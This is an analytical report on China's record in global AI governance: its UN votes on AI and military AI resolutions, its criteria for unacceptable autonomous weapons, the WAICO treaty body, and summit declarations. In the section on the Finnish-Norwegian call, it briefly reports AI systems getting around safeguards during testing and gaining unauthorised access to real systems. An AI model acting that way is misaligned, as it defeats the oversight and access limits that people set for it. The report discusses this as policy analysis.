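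The result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine explained that it had reservations about the expert nominated by Russia, who reportedly managed a leading state-owned bank. China therefore either voted in favour or was among the 72 of 193 members that didn't vote. A vote in favour seems much more likely, because China aligns itself with the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and Uruguay had just expressed regret on behalf of the Group of 77 and China that a vote was taking place at all.

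In the debate, China's representative urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The British representative asked for published procedures on how the scientists would use evidence and settle disagreements. Both requests are reasonable. Published procedures would do more to help the panel reach credible conclusions about a disputed danger, while a focus on capacity-building and development needs would do more for countries that have no AI industry.

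### The Russian draft of November 2026

Nine months later, the broad majority that had backed the panel split over a draft that was supposed to support it. Russia introduced the draft in the Second Committee to review the first year of the panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release.

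Russian reports give the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. The UN's figure is probably right, because it brings the total to 183 states, and EconoTimes reports totals of 183 and 184 for two other votes on drafts in the same committee. With 42 abstentions, the total would be only 178.

Much of the draft resembles what the Assembly had already adopted. It has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military AI. It also requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) ("Deputy Envoy to the UN: Russia Secured Adoption of AI Resolution"). The wording of this requirement closely follows the American resolution of 2024.

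Other parts of the draft go further. They affirm a central coordinating role for the UN in the global discussion of AI, which China wanted in 2024 but did not get. They also call for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty", according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) ("UN General Assembly Committee Approves Russian Draft Resolution on AI"). "Digital sovereignty" usually means a state's control over the data, networks and technology within its borders, and the Russian and Chinese governments both favor the term.

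#### China's vote

The evidence for China's vote comes from the Russian press. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) ("UN Approves Russian Draft Resolution on AI Governance") cites the state news agency TASS and names China among the supporters, with Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar. TASS had an interest in making the support look broad, but a false claim about a country as large as China would have been easy to expose because delegates see one another's votes on a screen. The UN's roll call is authoritative and should take precedence over any press report.

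The Russian press lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, but not China. If that list is complete, China supported Russia's 2026 draft less than it had supported the American draft in 2024. It may not have wanted to co-sponsor a text that was dividing the Assembly. Not co-sponsoring also left China free to explain its vote, though it would have had little need to do so if it fully agreed with the text.

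#### The objections and Russia's reply

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It probably meant open-source AI, because Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, acknowledged that critics had complained of too much attention to open-source technology. Either way, the American position had hardened since 2024, when the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution that praised open models in milder terms.

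Ireland, speaking for the European Union, argued that Russia's draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before governments had discussed the substance. That process is presumably the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the session that opens in September 2027. Under the 2025 resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are supposed to consult governments first and agree on priorities for that review. Russia's draft would have set out some priorities before those consultations began.

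Britain pointed out that the vote proved a lack of consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against.

Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes. Chumakov said that Russian negotiators had removed the most problematic passages after complaints about parallel talks, selective quotation from the summary of the first Dialogue, and open source. He said Moscow had not set out to break the consensus. In his view, the opponents objected to priority for developing countries and to concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also reports his accusation that Western governments used pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology.

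The European objection is hard to dismiss as a pretext, because EU members had welcomed the panel in February, and Mexico, which voted for Russia's draft, also asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue. Russia has a point about the United States, which calls the panel an overreach and was unlikely to vote for any text supporting it.

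None of the reported objections was that the draft did too little about dangerous AI, and Russia did not defend it by arguing that it addressed that danger. A government could have voted either way whether it was deeply worried about loss of control or had never considered it.

The General Assembly plenary is due to consider the draft resolution in December 2026, and China could still change or explain its position.

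### What support for these texts is worth as evidence

Fiji, Liberia and the Maldives were among the first sponsors of the American resolution in 2024. Nobody treats their sponsorship as evidence that their governments are worried about rogue AI, so it would be inconsistent to treat China's later sponsorship that way.

China's co-sponsorship of the American resolution is weak evidence that its government worries about frontier risk, because so many governments had good reasons to sign. If a worried government would have co-sponsored it 95 times in 100 and an unworried one 85 times in 100, an observer who had thought both equally likely should now put the chance of a worried government at 53 per cent (95 divided by 180). A Chinese draft resolution on testing models for loss of control would be stronger evidence. If a worried government would submit one 30 times in 100 and an unworried one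 5 times, the same observer should go from 50 to 86 per cent. These figures are invented, but co-sponsorship would remain weak evidence under any plausible ones.

China's own resolution does not mention catastrophic risk, but this omission is only slightly more informative, because the United States also left such risks out of its resolution even though the Biden administration worried about them. Biden's executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Vice President Harris spoke of "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" when she welcomed the UN resolution. According to the UN's press release, the American representative mentioned AI's "existential challenges" while introducing it. The United States probably left these risks out because it wanted more than a hundred co-sponsors and most of them cared more about development.

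China may have made the same calculation. In July 2024, the month of its UN resolution, the Party called for AI safety oversight, and by September TC260 had published a framework that covered both weapons and loss of control. China's diplomats were writing for a different audience, and their resolution did not reflect how much attention AI safety was getting in Beijing.

The texts are much better evidence of what China wants from other countries. In 2024, in February 2026 and, if TASS is right, in November 2026, it supported the same programme: more help for developing countries, a larger role for the UN, and fewer barriers to technology. That fits the influence reading well, but it also fits Beijing's own account, in which exclusion from AI is a harm in itself. The votes aren't evidence for one over the other, because a government would support such resolutions whether it sincerely wanted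 to help poorer countries or wanted them as customers.

The influence interpretation explains China's record less well when it comes to rivalry with the United States. China and the United States each supported both resolutions of 2024, which overlap enough for a rough test of whether China resists a rival's text. By 2026 the two countries were on opposite sides, mostly because the US position had changed. The United States had written the Assembly's first AI resolution, but it now denied that setting up a panel was the UN's role.

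The record includes no vote on a text that would burden a leading AI power. The closest candidate is a declaration rather than a General Assembly resolution. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Finland and Norway led a declaration by 22 countries that called for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment and raised the idea of an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. China did not sign. Mills is careless with other UN figures in the same article, so this account needs confirmation. Even if it is accurate, it tells us little about China in particular, because the United States and Britain didn't sign either. Britain runs one of the world's best-known institutes for testing frontier models, so declining to sign doesn't necessarily mean opposing such tests, and a government may object only to international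 supervision of them.

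## China's votes on military AI and nuclear command

China has supported General Assembly resolutions on military AI that call for further talks between governments and has abstained on those that press for limits on weapons. It does not appear to have voted against any. In 2025 it was more accommodating than the United States or Russia, which both voted against all three of that year's main resolutions.

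The resolutions cover autonomous weapons, the military use of AI in general, and the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Nuclear command, control and communications systems carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces.

### How China voted

| Resolution | Subject | For, against, abstaining | China | United States | Russia |
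|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | Autonomous weapons | 164-5-8 in committee; 152 in favour in the plenary | Abstained in committee | In favour | Against |
| 79/62 (2024) | Autonomous weapons | 166-3-15 | Abstained | In favour | Against |
| 80/57 (2025) | Autonomous weapons | 164-6-7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| 79/239 (2024) | Military AI | Adopted by vote | Probably in favour | In favour | Against |
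| 80/58 (2025) | Military AI | 167-5-5 | In favour | Against | Against |
| 80/23 (2025) | AI in nuclear command | 118-9-44 | Probably abstained | Against | Against |
| Draft of autumn 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 in favour in committee | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

China abstained in UN votes on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Computer Weekly, citing a UN meeting report, lists it among the eight states that abstained in committee in 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists it among 15 abstainers the next year. Several of the others, including Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states, border Russia and had obvious reasons to be wary of limits on new weapons. In 2025 only seven states abstained, and China was still one of them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions,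 Decisions of Its First Committee*.

The same UN account lists all ten states that voted against the 2025 text on military AI or abstained, and China is not among them. China voted on other texts at that meeting, so it almost certainly voted in favour of this one. It probably supported the 2024 version too, because the sponsors changed little between the two years.

China is much more likely to have abstained on the nuclear command resolution than to have voted for it, though this is an inference and the roll call should take precedence. The UN lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China gave an explanation of vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, so it presumably took part and either voted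 in favour or abstained. After the committee vote, Egypt, which supported the resolution, complained that "nuclear weapon states still elected to turn their back", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt is unlikely to have said this if China, one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, had just voted in favour.

The only available figure for the autumn 2026 committee vote comes from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, an undated announcement by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The announcement almost certainly refers to that vote, because its total matches none of the committee votes of the previous three years. The total is seven higher than the 156 votes in favour in committee in 2025, but the increase does not show that China voted in favour. Between the committee and plenary votes in 2025, the number in favour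 rose by eight while abstentions fell by only one, because most of the increase came from delegations that had missed the first vote.

### What China was voting on

The resolution China supported in 2025 makes very few demands. Its sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, proposed three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) records the Dutch delegate saying that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint". The UN secretariat estimated the additional cost at $77,600, mostly for conference services such as interpretation.

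Several governments objected even to this. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier. Russia complained of an "exclusively Western approach" based on "responsible use", and said it was unacceptable to exaggerate the risks of AI. Iran called the idea of responsible use ambiguous and restrictive, and argued that a few countries must not monopolise the technology.

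China often makes Iran's argument about monopolies and could have used it to justify abstaining. Instead, it voted for a text from two American allies and gave no explanation of vote. This is evidence against the version of the influence reading in which China resists safety texts whenever a rival's allies write them. The evidence is weak because a government with no intention of limiting its weapons could also agree to three days of talks.

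The resolutions on autonomous weapons are more demanding. In 2023 the committee stressed the "urgent need" to address the concerns such weapons raise. In 2024 it set up talks in New York open to every state, which Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* describes as a first. In 2025 the Assembly called on governments to finish drafting the elements of an international instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

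### The right forum and the right time

In October 2025, China told the First Committee that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, is "the most appropriate forum" for dealing with autonomous weapons (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). China supports negotiating a legally binding instrument there "when the conditions are mature", but first wants governments to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon and on the scope of the rules.

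China's preference for the CCW could explain its abstention in 2024, because the New York talks took the subject outside the convention, but not its abstention in 2025, when the resolution directed the work back to the CCW's own expert group in Geneva, where China wants it. China presumably still objected to the timing or the content, because the Assembly wanted the group to prepare for negotiations and China did not think governments had agreed on what they would be negotiating about.

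The choice of forum also affects how quickly governments can agree on anything. CCW members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement, whereas China can be outvoted in the General Assembly. A government that wants no rules would prefer the CCW, but so might one that wants strong rules, because rules won't restrain major military powers that reject them.

In the statement, China doesn't specify who decides when conditions are "mature" or what would show that they are, apart from agreement on definitions and scope. It can therefore support a treaty in principle indefinitely without having to accept one.

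### The demand on nuclear command

Mexico introduced the nuclear resolution and stressed that the text had no budget and created no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). But the resolution does demand that, until governments have eliminated nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over their command systems, including those that use AI.

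China's abstention seems odd, since Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the two commitments aren't quite the same. Suppose an AI system analyzes satellite data and produces a warning of incoming missiles, and a general then advises the leadership, which decides whether to fire. Humans would still control the decision, as Xi and Biden agreed. It is much harder to say whether anyone would have real oversight of the system that produced the warning, particularly if they had six minutes to check it. Klare notes that experts worry that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch in this kind of case.

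There were also more ordinary reasons to abstain. Japan thought the text did not balance the risks of AI against its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but objected that the drafters had confused general digital faults with weaknesses specific to AI and said too little about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

China may also have been more concerned about its arsenal than about AI. At the same plenary meeting, it was one of five states to vote against a Japanese resolution on steps towards nuclear disarmament, which Japan had revised to give more weight to transparency by nuclear-weapon states. The United States accuses China of building up its nuclear forces quickly and with little transparency. A government that prefers not to discuss its nuclear forces has a reason to avoid any Assembly text that makes demands on its command systems, whatever it thinks of AI.

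Britain, France and the United States all opposed the resolution, although they had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. A vote against it is therefore poor evidence that a government wants to let AI control its nuclear weapons. China's abstention shows that China, like the others, would rather make such promises itself than have the Assembly demand them, not that it has abandoned what Xi agreed with Biden. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step whose effect is limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without.

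### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China has proposed a definition of autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2018. That year, its delegates also said they would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which governments should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The paper listed five characteristics of unacceptable weapons.

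An operator might launch a drone that circles a battlefield for an hour, searching for tanks, and dives into the first one it recognises, without a person approving the strike.

| China's criterion | What it means | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Arguably not: a person chose the place and time |
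| Impossible to terminate | Once it has started, nobody can stop it | No, provided the recall signal works |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and injures whatever the conditions, setting or target | No: it attacks only what it takes for a tank |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No: its software stays the same in flight |

The drone clearly meets one of the five criteria. By contrast, it plainly meets the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

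China's paper is not entirely clear about how its criteria for unacceptable weapons combine, but they only make sense if a weapon has to meet all of them, since lethality alone would otherwise make every rifle unacceptable.

### Would the definition touch China's own programmes?

Critics say that China defines the problem so narrowly that a ban would not cover its own weapons. Human Rights Watch notes that many of the states that voted against the 2024 resolution or abstained have invested heavily in autonomous weapons for use on land, at sea and in the air. It doesn't single out China, but China is one of those states.

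This criticism of the ban is largely right. No sensible commander wants a weapon that can't be stopped, kills regardless of the target and changes in unexpected ways, because it might attack the side that launched it. China would lose almost nothing by giving up such weapons, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. If a weapon did meet all five criteria, its manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a recall button.

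China replies that its proposal would also regulate the weapons it does not ban. Its 2022 paper calls these acceptable weapons and would require them to remain under human control, comply with the laws of war and allow a person to suspend them at any time. In its 2025 statement, China adds that governments should show restraint in developing AI weapons and balance "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns".

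This reply is better than it may look, because the requirement to be able to suspend a weapon at any time could be quite strict. Armies want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone. Without the link, a remotely piloted drone is useless, but the drone in the example keeps searching for targets and nobody can recall it. If China means "at any time" literally, that drone is unacceptable to use, or at least has to abort when it loses contact. An army that accepted this would lose much of the benefit of autonomy.

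It is unclear whether China means that. Its proposal gives outsiders no test to apply and no way to inspect anything, so each army would judge its own weapons, and the strict half of the proposal would depend on trust. The other half would be a clear prohibition, but it covers almost no weapons.

The policies of the United States and Russia, neither of which wants a binding treaty, would also permit the drone, so China's position is not unusually cynical. Two of China's criteria, impossibility of termination and evolution, describe something close to what AI researchers call loss of control. Chinese diplomats were expressing concern, at least on paper, about machines that people couldn't stop six years before TC260 put the idea in its safety framework. Their criteria did not constrain the People's Liberation Army, as one would expect from a defence ministry whether or not the concern was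 sincere.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits outside the UN on responsible AI in the military domain. China endorsed the "call to action" at the first one, in The Hague in February 2023. It did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024 or the declaration in Spain in February 2026.

The main reason is probably that the documents became more specific. The call to action was a broad statement of principles, and the blueprint went further into how armed forces should keep humans involved. This would match the votes in New York, where China also becomes less supportive as the texts become more demanding. China's preference for the UN as the main channel may also be part of the reason, as it supports the same two sponsors' work when they bring it to the General Assembly, but the summit in The Hague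 was outside the UN too.

The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 documents but declined the 2026 one, in line with its new votes at the UN. Because neither of the two leading AI powers endorsed the 2026 document, China's refusal that year is less informative than its refusal in Seoul, where the United States signed.

### China in the Security Council

The Security Council now discusses AI regularly. South Korea convened a high-level open debate in September 2025. At another meeting on AI and international security in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked governments to give equal weight to development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese report.

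Fu's statement of 24 November 2026, at a debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change, is more informative. Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026) ("China Stresses the Proper Use and Governance of Emerging Technologies") has the fullest account. Fu said that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace or make conflicts worse. Fu also said that governments should treat safety and controllability as a minimum requirement, deal with the "inherent and derivative risks" of AI, and keep it under human control at all times.

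That wording is almost identical to Xi's from July, so it is weak evidence of what Fu or the foreign ministry thinks. It does show that China has carried the language on human control from a technology conference in Shanghai into its statements on war and peace.

The rest of the speech contains some support for each of the three readings. Fu warned that disinformation and hate speech could damage social stability, the main theme of the control reading. He also asked for an open and "non-discriminatory" environment for technology, a word China also used in its 2024 resolution, and told governments to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and "erecting technological barriers". China had made a similar complaint a year earlier, when Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, told the First Committee that a certain country uses cybersecurity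 as a tool to suppress others.

Xinhua's shorter English report, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), includes the passage on technological barriers but leaves out the one on keeping AI under human control. This is weak evidence that loss of control is not just a phrase for foreign audiences, since if it were, one might expect the state news agency to keep the passage on control and cut the other. An editor may have been short of space, though, and Fu was addressing foreigners in the first place.

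Fu's most useful remark for military AI was that technology has shortened the time between receiving information and acting on it, so governments should stay calm in a crisis and leave enough room for diplomacy. Having less time to decide is a real danger, and it applies directly to AI in nuclear command. But Xinhua's account contains no proposal for dealing with it, such as a minimum delay before a launch or a ban on automated responses, and nothing specific on autonomous weapons.

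### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Three days before Fu's speech, the CCW's members agreed at the end of their review conference in Geneva to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged delegates from over 120 states in a video message to go further, towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Many countries supported a new treaty, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

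The UN talks on AI killer robots ended with an agreement to hold more talks. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reports that Russia was still holding up the negotiations the day before they ended. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that governments left open whether any future rules would be binding.

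The CCW works by consensus, so China must at least have been willing to let the decision through. It gave up very little, because the work stays in the forum it prefers, the legal status of the result is unsettled, and the United States and Russia took the blame for the delay. It is impossible to tell from the outcome alone whether China wanted a stronger agreement or was relieved to get a weak one.

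In October, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was launching a separate effort on military AI in general. But the Geneva talks matter more for China's position, because governments there now have two years to write rules and must decide which weapons those rules cover.

That removes China's main stated reason for waiting. If China insists that a weapon must meet all five of its criteria to be prohibited, the critics will have been right about the definition's purpose. If it accepts a rule that an autonomous weapon must break off its attack when it loses contact with its operator, it will have agreed to limit weapons its own forces would want to use.

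## China's own proposals for global AI governance

Besides its General Assembly resolutions, China has made several proposals for governing AI globally. A 2025 plan has the most detailed safety provisions, but no government body is clearly responsible for carrying it out. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a treaty, a headquarters and member states, but it will mostly help developing countries get and use AI.

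| Proposal | Safety | Access, sovereignty and development | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Tests matched to risk, human control, action against misuse by terrorists and criminals | Respect for sovereignty, no "exclusive groups", a larger say for developing countries | Statement of principles |
| AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, September 2024 | One of five goals | Infrastructure, industry, skills and data | Promises by China |
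| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Shared testing, threat information, emergency response, safety research | Innovation, infrastructure, sustainability | Conference document |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | A general aim | Training, technology, industrial cooperation | Treaty |

### Three plans, 2023 to 2025

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The initiative's safety passages are sensible but very general. For example, it says developers should make their systems more explainable and predictable, but it doesn't name any dangerous capabilities they should test for.

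In the more pointed passages on trade, China opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The United States had tightened its chip export controls the day before. Chinese officials must have drafted the text earlier than that, but the first version of the controls was already a year old, and everyone at the forum would have understood that the officials meant the United States.

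Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the capacity-building plan in New York in September 2024, less than three months after the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on the same subject. China's promises included ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. In December 2024, China and Zambia set up a "group of friends" at the UN, an informal group of delegations that want to keep a subject on the agenda. Such a group has no powers, and its leaders don't have to vote together. Zambia later abstained on the Russian AI draft that China reportedly supported.

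China published the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* counts 13 proposals in the plan and finds detailed safety provisions among them. Under these provisions, governments would assess AI risks, prepare emergency responses and share information about threats. They would also spend more on making AI systems interpretable and write safety guidelines for open-source developers.

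The most practical of China's proposals is a shared platform for safety tests whose results several countries would accept. If Brazil and Indonesia both trusted the same test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, a developer could test its model once, and a government without its own experts could rely on the result. The platform would also make it easier for Chinese companies to sell abroad, but that isn't a reason to oppose it. The tests would still have to be good, and a platform that certified only content controls would not reduce the risks from frontier models.

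It is unclear who would build what the plan proposes. Concordia AI points out that China issued the plan under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government, and did not name a body to implement it. A ministerial meeting at the same conference, with more than 30 countries and international organisations, had no immediate results. There, China's science minister, Yin Hejun, described technological monopolies and the gap between rich and poor countries as major challenges of AI.

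### What WAICO is for

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference. At that stage China had only "tentatively" chosen Shanghai as the headquarters. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

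A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is meant to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November, the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

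On 17 July Xi told the World AI Conference that WAICO had "come into being". Two days later, Xinhua's Chinese report more cautiously described the signing as important progress that laid a foundation for formally establishing the organisation. China became the first member to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said it was still working to get the organisation running.

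The agreement covers WAICO's functions, structure, membership and decision-making. Xinhua gives three priorities for its work:

1. Capacity-building, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research.
2. Matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, while encouraging open-source development and industrial cooperation.
3. Support for the UN, including carrying out the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

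The three do not include safety testing or the guidelines that Ma promised in 2025. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, does list the promotion of safe and ethical AI among WAICO's objectives. But Chinese announcements of the signing and ratification mention no power to inspect a developer, test a model or investigate an accident. They also give no budget, so it is hard to judge how much WAICO could do even for capacity-building.

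Xinhua adds that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. This wording allows for necessary constraints, but Xinhua does not specify any. The assurance probably helps recruit members, since few governments would join a new body that might restrict an industry they are still trying to build. It also protects China, which does far more AI development than any other member.

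WAICO could still take on safety work by hosting the shared testing platform in the 2025 plan, which has no host yet. Many WAICO members would struggle to build their own testing institutes. If WAICO hosted the platform and published results for Chinese models, including bad ones, that would be good evidence that China is concerned about safety. For now, no institution is responsible for China's most detailed safety proposals, and WAICO has no clear safety work, which supports the influence reading. The evidence would be stronger if China had rejected a proposal to give WAICO such work.

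### The pledges of July 2026

Xi made three measurable promises in his WAIC speech, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Over five years, China will:

- offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars;
- develop AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and BRICS;
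- enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI system for weather warnings.

If 5,000 places were spread evenly over the 134 developing countries in the Group of 77, each country would get seven or eight a year. That could matter a great deal to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it would not be enough to build a national AI industry.

All three pledges are about access. MAZU may save lives by using AI for public safety, but it doesn't make AI itself safer. Some of the courses might cover testing or incident response, though Xi didn't say so. In the same speech he called for keeping AI under human control, but he attached no number, date or offer of help to that call.

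Two agencies published international plans around the same time. Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that the NDRC's plan for cooperation on AI development promises "global public scientific goods" for the Global South. The CAC's plan covers the global governance of AI agents and has a section on "respecting diverse governance models".

Respect for diversity makes sense for many AI rules, such as those on what a chatbot may say to a teenager, where countries can reasonably disagree. It works less well for agents, because an agent that one country allows to run with little supervision can break into a computer in another. The CAC's domestic guidelines on agents deal with this danger more directly.

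Costigan also doubts that China would always apply the principle. Taiwan is developing a language model based on its own government data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Beijing seems very unlikely to support the project in the name of diversity.

### What China has signed elsewhere

China's choices at other countries' summits are a useful comparison, because there it had to accept or refuse somebody else's priorities.

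| Text | Main content | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and governments should study the risks together | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Governments should help identify thresholds for severe risks | Attended but did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | AI should be inclusive, sustainable and open to more countries | Signed | Declined | Declined |
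| Call led by Finland and Norway, September 2026 | Mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a possible international institution | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories |

The Paris statement was the closest to China's own programme, so it was easy for China to sign. The Bletchley Declaration is better evidence that China is concerned about frontier risk, because that was its subject and China accepted its warning about catastrophe, though the declaration required nothing new. The Seoul statement was more specific, describing models that might evade human oversight or help someone make a biological weapon, and China did not sign it.

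China's record on military AI is similar, in that it has given less support to more specific texts. But it is risky to infer a government's beliefs from its refusal to sign a text. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) makes China's refusal of the non-binding Seoul text on military AI sound alarming. Yet two months later Xi agreed with Biden that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, so China evidently had not refused because it wanted AI to control them.

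The refusals by Britain and the United States to sign the Paris statement are just as hard to interpret. Britain wanted more from the text, complaining that it lacked practical detail on governance and did too little on national security. The United States probably wanted less, since its vice president, J.D. Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

#### The Finnish and Norwegian call

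The text of the September 2026 declaration is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It begins with AI systems that have got around safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories want AI to remain under human control, and they make three requests:

- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
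- Governments should coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and help every region get the expertise it needs.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes a capability threshold.

Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, had signed by its launch on 21 September. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which probably explains why press counts vary. China, the United States and Britain were not among the signatories. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight* (2026) also reports that the United States and China stayed out. Other countries could join later, and Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) ("Norway Asks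 the EU to Focus on Concrete Results in AI") put the total at about 30 by early November. It names Canada and South Africa among them, and would surely have mentioned China or the United States if either had signed.

Beijing doesn't seem to have explained its absence. The closest it came was a foreign ministry statement six days before the launch, replying to American technology executives who wanted to slow AI development. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the UN should be the main channel. Guo also wanted governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent [AI] from getting out of control".

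China could have agreed to much of the Finnish and Norwegian text on those grounds. The signatories direct their institutional proposal to UN members and ask governments not to widen the gap in access to AI. China's 2023 initiative supported UN discussions on an institution to govern AI, and its 2025 plan included testing and emergency response. China also had a diplomatic channel, since Foreign Minister Wang Yi had visited Finland, Norway, Denmark and Sweden in July 2026. Xinhua's *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance* (2026) reports that both sides agreed to talk more about AI governance.

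China's plans don't provide for checks by outsiders, whereas the call asks for mandatory tests, independent evaluators with access to the models, and verification. Under such checks, a Chinese developer might have to show a foreign expert how its best model works, and China may fear that the knowledge would leak. That would match McGuire's and Sheehan's expectation that Beijing will for now refuse limits that others can check.

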